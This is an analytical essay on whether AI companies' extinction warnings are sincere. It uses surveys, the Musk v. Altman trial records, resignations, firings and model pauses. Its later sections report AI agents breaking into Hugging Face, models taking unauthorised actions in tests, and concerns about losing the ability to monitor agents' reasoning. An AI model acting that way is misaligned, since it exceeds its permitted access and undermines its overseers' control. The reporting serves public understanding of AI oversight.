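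Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake. Respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

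Several other surveys used different questions or respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first AI Impacts round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience of an event at Harvard. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted their open-ended answers by hand, as described in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The newest poll, from October 2026, included only 103 researchers and is reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

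| Who answered | What they estimated or named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2016 | Chance that the long-run effect of machines that outperform people is "extremely bad", for example extinction | Median 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI authors, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Almost the same | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% |
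| AI researchers, University College London survey | Their biggest worry, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
| AI researchers, October 2026 | Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century | Over 40% of them said at least 10% |

The median for AI authors doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so opinion moved less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. When about half of them answer 10% or more, a few people changing their answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

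The question's wording matters at least as much. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, and 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a mechanism apparently made the danger easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance.

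Forecasts of AI progress were even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. If a change of wording can add half a century to a forecast, the individual percentages for extinction are not precise enough to put into a model of how much to spend on AI safety.

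The contrast with the University College London survey is simpler to explain. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity may still name disinformation as their biggest worry, because it is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals.

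### Who didn't answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not respond. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested more generally that researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to open such a survey.

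According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, two types of question mentioned extinction, and 97% of respondents in 2023 answered a version of one and 95% a version of the other. The popular criticism that very few people answered these questions is therefore wrong. It can look that way because each person saw only some versions of the questions.

Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure bias in who took part. Such checks can compare respondents with non-respondents on recorded characteristics, but nobody recorded what the non-respondents thought about extinction. The safest conclusion is that about 760 published AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more in December 2024. That is roughly half of those who answered but less than 4% of those invited, and the true share of the field could be anywhere between those two figures.

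The sample also has few people from frontier developers, whose staff now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, has tried to fill this gap by filming interviews with current and former employees. It has published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews show that some insiders hold these views, but not how many.

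### From belief to decisions

Support for safety research extends beyond researchers who fear extinction. In 2016, 47% of surveyed researchers wanted AI safety to have higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, put the figure at 68%. In December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. The samples and questions differ, but most of the increase seems to have come before ChatGPT. The 2021 question defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so a researcher who had never thought about extinction could easily support it.

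People who want more safety research don't necessarily want slower AI. AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. In the October 2026 poll, almost 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. That poll had 103 respondents, so its larger percentages could be off by about ten points by chance.

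Researchers' stated priorities don't determine their own work either. AI Impacts drew its sample partly from the three leading machine-learning conferences, where safety papers are still a small minority. If 72% of the people who publish there want more safety research, most of them must work on other topics. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a specialist in computer vision may think the field needs more alignment researchers but that she would make a poor one. Her employer, funding and training affect what she does next at least as much as her estimate of the risk does.

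The same problem arises with people who did choose safety. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. He may well be right about himself, but he also has an interesting job at a rich company, and we can't learn from an interview what he would do if these two reasons for staying conflicted. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

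Applications are better evidence than stated opinions, because applying takes effort. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. Some of those applicants must be worried about AI, but the programme also became a route to well-paid jobs in a fashionable field.

Surveys and interviews can establish how common a belief is and how long people have held it. In 2016, the median AI researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, though only 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely right than wrong. The worry therefore predates the current AI boom and the companies' publicity about it, which counts against the idea that marketing created the worry.

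### Whether extinction stories distract readers

Critics claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

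Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments were large enough that they would probably have detected even a small drop in that concern. They averaged 3,600 people each, and even if each was split into four equal groups, comparing two groups of 900 would usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). They could still have missed a smaller drop, or one that builds up over years of news coverage.

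The result is good evidence against the claim that readers have a fixed supply of worry, but budgets are often fixed. Suppose a foundation gives $6 million a year to groups that fight discrimination and $4 million to pandemic prevention, and then decides to spend $3 million on alignment. It can take the money from the discrimination grants, the pandemic grants, or its endowment. Its staff could care about discrimination as much as before in all three cases, but the groups fighting it would lose half their funding from the foundation in the first case and nothing in the other two.

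Lawmakers also have time for only so many committee hearings, and editors have room for only so many front-page stories. Lawmakers, editors and foundation staff differ from typical survey participants. Lawmakers hear from lobbyists and party leaders, and foundation staff may spend months on a subject before making a grant.

A direct test would be to compare foundations that began funding alignment with similar ones that didn't, and see whether the first group's grants for work on discrimination, labour or privacy fell behind in the following years. This comparison would still miss a new donor who gave everything to alignment after reading about extinction, but would otherwise have given it to a group working on discrimination.

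## What private documents and testimony show about motives

Executives have less reason to perform for the public in private writing, and witnesses under oath face cross-examination and can go to prison for lying. But some of these statements are much better evidence of motive than others. A journal usually has no intended reader. An email to a possible donor is partly a sales pitch, even if the sender expected nobody else to read it. A defendant who testifies years later, with billions of dollars at stake, may be honest but has had a long time to settle on a flattering version of events.

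Such private documents usually become public through lawsuits. In the United States, each side can demand the other's relevant papers before the trial, and its lawyers then choose the passages that help their client. Most of what the public knows about the private views of OpenAI's founders comes from Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who had given about $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of secretly turning it into a business. A donor who dislikes how a charity later spends the money normally has no remedy unless somebody lied at the time of the gift (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyers therefore searched the files for evidence of broken promises and greed, and had little reason to look for views on alignment research.

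OpenAI answered the lawsuit by publishing its own selection of emails, in which Musk had supported raising huge sums, according to Fortune (2024). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, narrowed the record further. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that she stopped Stuart Russell, an expert witness on AI safety, from using the word "extinction" because it could prejudice the jury. Extinction's small part in the trial therefore doesn't show how much the founders thought about it.

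### What Altman told Musk in 2015

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while the staff earned what they might at a successful startup. Competition with Google and the chance to make a lot of money were therefore part of the plan from the beginning.

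On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller proposal, quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. OpenAI would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", five board members would settle hard questions about its use, and "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk replied the next day, "Agree on all."

The June email is weaker evidence of Altman's motives than it looks. Musk had already said in public that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so anyone who wanted his money would have promised him that AI would be developed safely. The blog post is better evidence, even though it was public, because Altman wrote it before he had an AI company to promote.

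The email also shows that Altman meant more than alignment by "safety". He thought the future would be safest if many people had access to AI, which is a view about who should hold power. Alignment concerns whether anyone could control such a system at all. Fear that a rival will control AGI is a reason to build it faster, but fear that nobody will be able to control it is a reason to wait.

### The dispute over control in 2017

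In December 2015 the founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. A draft of its mission statement described it as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". According to OpenAI's website, research on a system that played the video game Dota had shown by early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, thought the hardware might cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI raised roughly $135 million in donations as a nonprofit, about a third of it from Musk. Even if the hardware had cost only $1 billion, that would have been about seven times what donors gave.

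Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever spent about six weeks that August and September trying to agree on a new structure. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would not accept any arrangement that gave one person absolute control of AGI. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that OpenAI's leaders worried Musk "could become a dictator". In a 20 September email with the subject line "honest thoughts", Sutskever reminded Musk that they all feared a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said it made no sense to create the same danger themselves. He also asked Altman whether AGI was his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

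Musk replied that he had had enough. He told them either to leave and start something of their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he refused to keep providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He later suggested merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

These emails are unusually good evidence, because the founders were criticising one another and the exchange damaged their relationship. They show real fear of a catastrophe in which one man permanently controls a very powerful technology. That could count as an existential risk on Bostrom's definition, since it might permanently curtail humanity's potential. But the emails show that each founder trusted himself with AGI more than he trusted the others, and none proposed to stop building it.

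### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept private notes during the negotiations, and the court unsealed many of them in January 2026. In the most quoted entry, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge's order dates it to September 2017, while PC Gamer gives August. He also wrote that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" their ability to choose and "the economics".

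On 6 November 2017 Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a b-corp, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He noted that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they changed the structure three months later, "then it was a lie". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) quotes an entry about the same meeting, in which he wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the nonprofit" from Musk and convert it without him.

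OpenAI has acknowledged that the journal is real, though according to Tom's Hardware its published rebuttal did not address the passage about $1 billion. In his deposition, Brockman called wealth a secondary motive that "definitely mattered", and he told the jury that the mission came first. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, and that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he hadn't donated most of it to the nonprofit.

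The journal leaves little doubt that money influenced one of OpenAI's founders when he was choosing its structure, but it doesn't follow that he thought the danger was invented. If the self-interest account were right, we would expect leaders to privately doubt the danger or discuss its value as marketing. A note in which a founder called the safety mission a sales trick would have helped Musk's lawyers at trial, because it would have proved that the promises to Musk were false from the start. None of the widely quoted passages comes close to that. This is modest evidence against the crudest version of the account, in which the fear was fake all along, but not against the view that money came to matter more.

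Altman's private statements about money are harder to use as evidence of his motives. In August 2018 he emailed Musk that he did not plan to take equity in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and was "not doing this for the money anyway", but Musk was a former donor who suspected that he was. At the trial, Molo asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

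Musk's conduct also fits badly with his stated principles. He told the court that AGI was too dangerous to leave to people seeking profit, but he is now developing it inside SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. In 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets. When a young safety researcher at OpenAI warned him at a staff meeting that a race to AGI could be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass".

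### What the verdict decided

The trial began on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer called the verdict technical, and OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accepted that it left that question open. OpenAI maintains that nobody promised Musk a permanent nonprofit, that he knew this, and that he sued to weaken a competitor after failing to get control of it. Altman testified that he and the other founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good their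 intentions.

### How fear of one developer created the next

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when they had no comparable rival to respond to. Concern about extinction was one of several influences, as was scientific ambition. Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. DeepMind's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Musk, who both worried about AI.

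Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman's May 2015 email shows that fear of Google then became a reason to start OpenAI. By 2020 some of OpenAI's staff had lost confidence in its leaders. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

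Each new company gave the older ones another competitor. Anthropic's future founders had also done much of the technical work that made the race possible. At OpenAI, several of them helped show how predictably language models improve with more data and compute, and then helped build GPT-3, which convinced many others that large models were worth the money. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot within months.

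In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with accelerating the field, in part by helping DeepMind get funded. Altman was teasing a critic, and he had an interest in presenting his company as something his opponents had helped to create. But the claim about DeepMind's funding is accurate. Hassabis and Legg pitched DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel around a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute had organised, and Thiel became one of their first backers.

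The trial confirmed that OpenAI met Anthropic to discuss a merger after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. A merger would have left one fewer developer in the race, which could have reversed the pattern. Altman returned within days, and the companies remained rivals.

### Whether someone else would have built it

The founders reply that the technology was coming anyway, as Altman had already assumed in May 2015. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google demonstrated its conversational model LaMDA more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Google could therefore have released a chatbot without OpenAI, though it might have waited longer.

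"Someone else would have done it" can be nearly true for each founder but false for all of them together. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of building AGI by some date, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 50% with one company, 75% with two, about 88% with three and about 94% with four. The founders of the fourth company can truthfully say they added only six percentage points. But the three later companies together added 44 points, and the founders of each could cite the existing companies as proof that the technology was inevitable. Real companies aren't independent, because they copy one another's discoveries, which speeds them all up, and compete for the same chips and engineers, which slows each of them down.

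No one can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI or Anthropic. Chips were getting cheaper and academic researchers were publishing better methods during the same years, so faster progress after a company's founding doesn't show that the company caused it. Dated internal records from Google would help. If its managers had already approved large language models for release in 2021, OpenAI changed little, but if they approved them only after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI probably made the commercial race start earlier, though how much earlier would remain a guess.

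Employees apply the founders' argument to themselves. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, describes his former colleagues' reasoning in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). They feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

### The departures of 2024

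Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team had struggled to get the compute OpenAI had promised. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left the company, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks.

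Another of the eight, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI. Under the company's exit papers at the time, people who refused to promise not to disparage it could lose their vested shares. After journalists exposed the terms that month, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped them. Testimony from people who left before the change is therefore probably more favourable to OpenAI than their real opinions were.

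Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI. He described those who left as "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* notes that many of them stayed in AI. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, went to Anthropic. Moving to a competitor is good evidence that they distrusted OpenAI, but it isn't much of a sacrifice, and it strengthened a rival that OpenAI then had to keep up with.

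### What employees said in 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development. Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, especially when so many colleagues sign too, but the signatories were asking for something that could lower the value of their own shares.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon, 27, had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic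 Researcher Quits* reproduces much of the thread.

Coxon's is the most direct public testimony on whether the companies' fear is real, and he gave it at some financial cost. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told her he no longer had anything to gain from inflating Anthropic's value. But he still has equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening people raises the value of AI companies. He also gained attention. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, his thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation.

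Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He had moved there because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal interview. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing on. His testimony closely fits the competition account, and the remark about paranoia also gives some support to the acceleration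 account.

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, though he said current models don't pose this threat. He also said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, said that more senior people in the field tend to be more worried (Computertrends, *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*, 2026, in Czech). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published proposals for slowing the industry down while Anthropic continued to build.

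A company that wanted to reassure hospitals and banks would be unlikely to advertise that it has no plan for aligning its future products. The statements are therefore better evidence of sincerity than a polished warning from the press office, but they are poor evidence that the danger is as large as Hubinger thinks. Critics quoted in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* object that nobody can verify or disprove such claims. The article also distorts Hubinger's personal estimate by presenting it as Anthropic's. Security experts interviewed for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* said the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

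Benton published his reasons three days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building, and recalled that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before language models were lucrative. Benton thinks competition leads every frontier developer to underinvest in safety, and that companies that agreed to hold back together would risk breaking antitrust law. He was moving to METR, which gave him a professional interest in the outside assessments he recommended, though the move would also make sense if he believed in them.

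### A complaint that doesn't depend on extinction

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw those for 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in the Atlantic. His main worry was ordinary carelessness. As far as he knows, he writes in passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running nuclear reactors without accidents. He wanted OpenAI to hire such people and adopt the layers of checks they use. He also thought that nobody yet knows how to make more capable models behave safely when no one is watching, and that developers need new science before building such models.

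Robinson was criticising "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to popularise the idea because people had taken it as permission to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a massive success, and that if further scaling has become too dangerous, people found that out because models were released.

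Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called Robinson's central criticism correct. He added that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk and, as far as he knew, was not an effective altruist. This makes Robinson a useful witness, because nobody can dismiss his account as the product of a community that already expected disaster. It also means that his resignation is not evidence about whether fear of extinction is justified.

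OpenAI rejected his description. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, as it did several times in 2026. It also said it was improving security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* reports that in August OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of new models. OpenAI said other teams had taken over its work.

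### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him, without details and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

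Balesni says OpenAI implied that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies having done so. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they feared the dismissals would discourage others from speaking up or working closely with outside evaluators.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken company rules. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

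The researchers' earlier posts give OpenAI's denial some support. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 10 September Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, while identifying himself as an OpenAI employee. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. They kept their jobs for about three more weeks. But a company risks much less by tolerating gloomy posts than by letting an outside evaluator see how its agents misbehave, which is what the researchers' complaint is about. METR could help settle the matter by saying what Korbak told it, and OpenAI could help by publishing the rule it says he broke.

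## What delayed and withheld models show about pace

A company can hold back an AI model by postponing its training, keeping the finished model from its own capability researchers, or using it internally without selling it. Postponing training delays the model and probably its successors. Restricting internal use slows research only as much as the model would have sped it up. Withholding the model from customers loses sales but may not slow research, because the company's engineers can still use it to build the next one. News reports call all three "pauses", so the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it slowed development.

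### Restraint before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might use it to generate fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages in May and published the full model in November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. The nine-month delay affected only the release, and OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 the following year. OpenAI lost almost nothing by the delay, since it had no commercial product yet, and the announcement made it famous. Some AI researchers thought the decision was wise, and others called it a publicity stunt.

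Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of its model Claude that spring and used it for safety research, but didn't release it until March 2023, when it explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and taken the lead in consumer chatbots. Few outsiders knew about Claude while Anthropic was holding it back, so a wish for publicity can't explain the decision. That makes it better evidence of sincerity than the delayed release of GPT-2. But the sacrifice may have seemed modest to Anthropic's leaders in 2022, since ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI. Holding Claude back also didn't prevent the chatbot race, because OpenAI started it within months.

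The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories did not quickly agree. No frontier developer announced a pause in response. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so OpenAI may, for its own reasons, have done part of what the letter called for.

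Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then", because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But the letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. This is close to what Amodei now wants. His objection is stronger against a pause for laboratory research than against a pause for building institutions, because institutions can take years to build and building them doesn't require a dangerous model to study.

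### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers or helping novices make biological weapons. It would not release a model that was too risky until sufficient protections were in place. Other leading developers soon wrote similar policies, all of them voluntary.

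Anthropic began changing its policy before the policy had stopped anything important. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections, without the detailed level 4 warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. The episode showed that Anthropic could rewrite a rule that had become inconvenient, though the missing tests may have made no difference to the safety of Claude Opus 4.

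In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a summary of press reports, says the new policy essentially lets Anthropic release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead. An Anthropic spokeswoman told Time that government policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, while federal discussions of safety had made little progress.

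The argument for the change is reasonable. If a dangerous model is already on sale, a company that withholds a second one loses sales and removes only part of the danger. But if every developer adopts the same rule, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The argument is also weaker for training than for release, because a company that keeps training more powerful models puts pressure on its rivals even if it sells none of those models.

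The February change is direct evidence for the competition account, since Anthropic cited competitors as the reason. It removed the company's obligation to pause. Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, but outsiders could no longer predict from the policy whether it would.

### Models that customers could not buy

In the same month, Anthropic first had what it calls Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until then only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use them. Amodei estimated that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

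He made that estimate in October while defending his company against a critic, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. The estimate is still plausible, because businesses pay for the best model they can get, and rivals had four months to improve theirs. But any lead Anthropic lost was mainly in products, because it could still learn from Mythos while keeping it from customers.

The safety benefit is also uncertain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. By October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software. The delay may have given defenders a few months to repair the most serious weaknesses, but it could not keep the capability rare for long.

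Anthropic has withheld a stronger model for longer. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a company risk report on Model 2, an unnamed system that Anthropic did not plan to release. Its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Such a decision could even widen the gap between what the public can see and what the company can do, because customers would get safer products while the model kept helping Anthropic build its successors.

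The White House forced one interruption in June. On 12 June it ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the technology and cybersecurity industries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the company added new safeguards and restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The suspension shows how quickly a government can withdraw a model, but it is not evidence about what Anthropic's leaders fear.

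### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Kahn (2026) reported on 18 August in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*. The pause covered reinforcement learning to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. However, some customers began to receive Astra on 3 September.

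*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after Mythos 5 and other models took unauthorised actions during tests. Anthropic's own post described a narrower pause, covering higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside cyber evaluations. Product teams also stopped developing new features while staff moved to security work. Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That condition gave the company a reason to finish the repairs quickly, but it also meant the pause would end when those specific problems were fixed.

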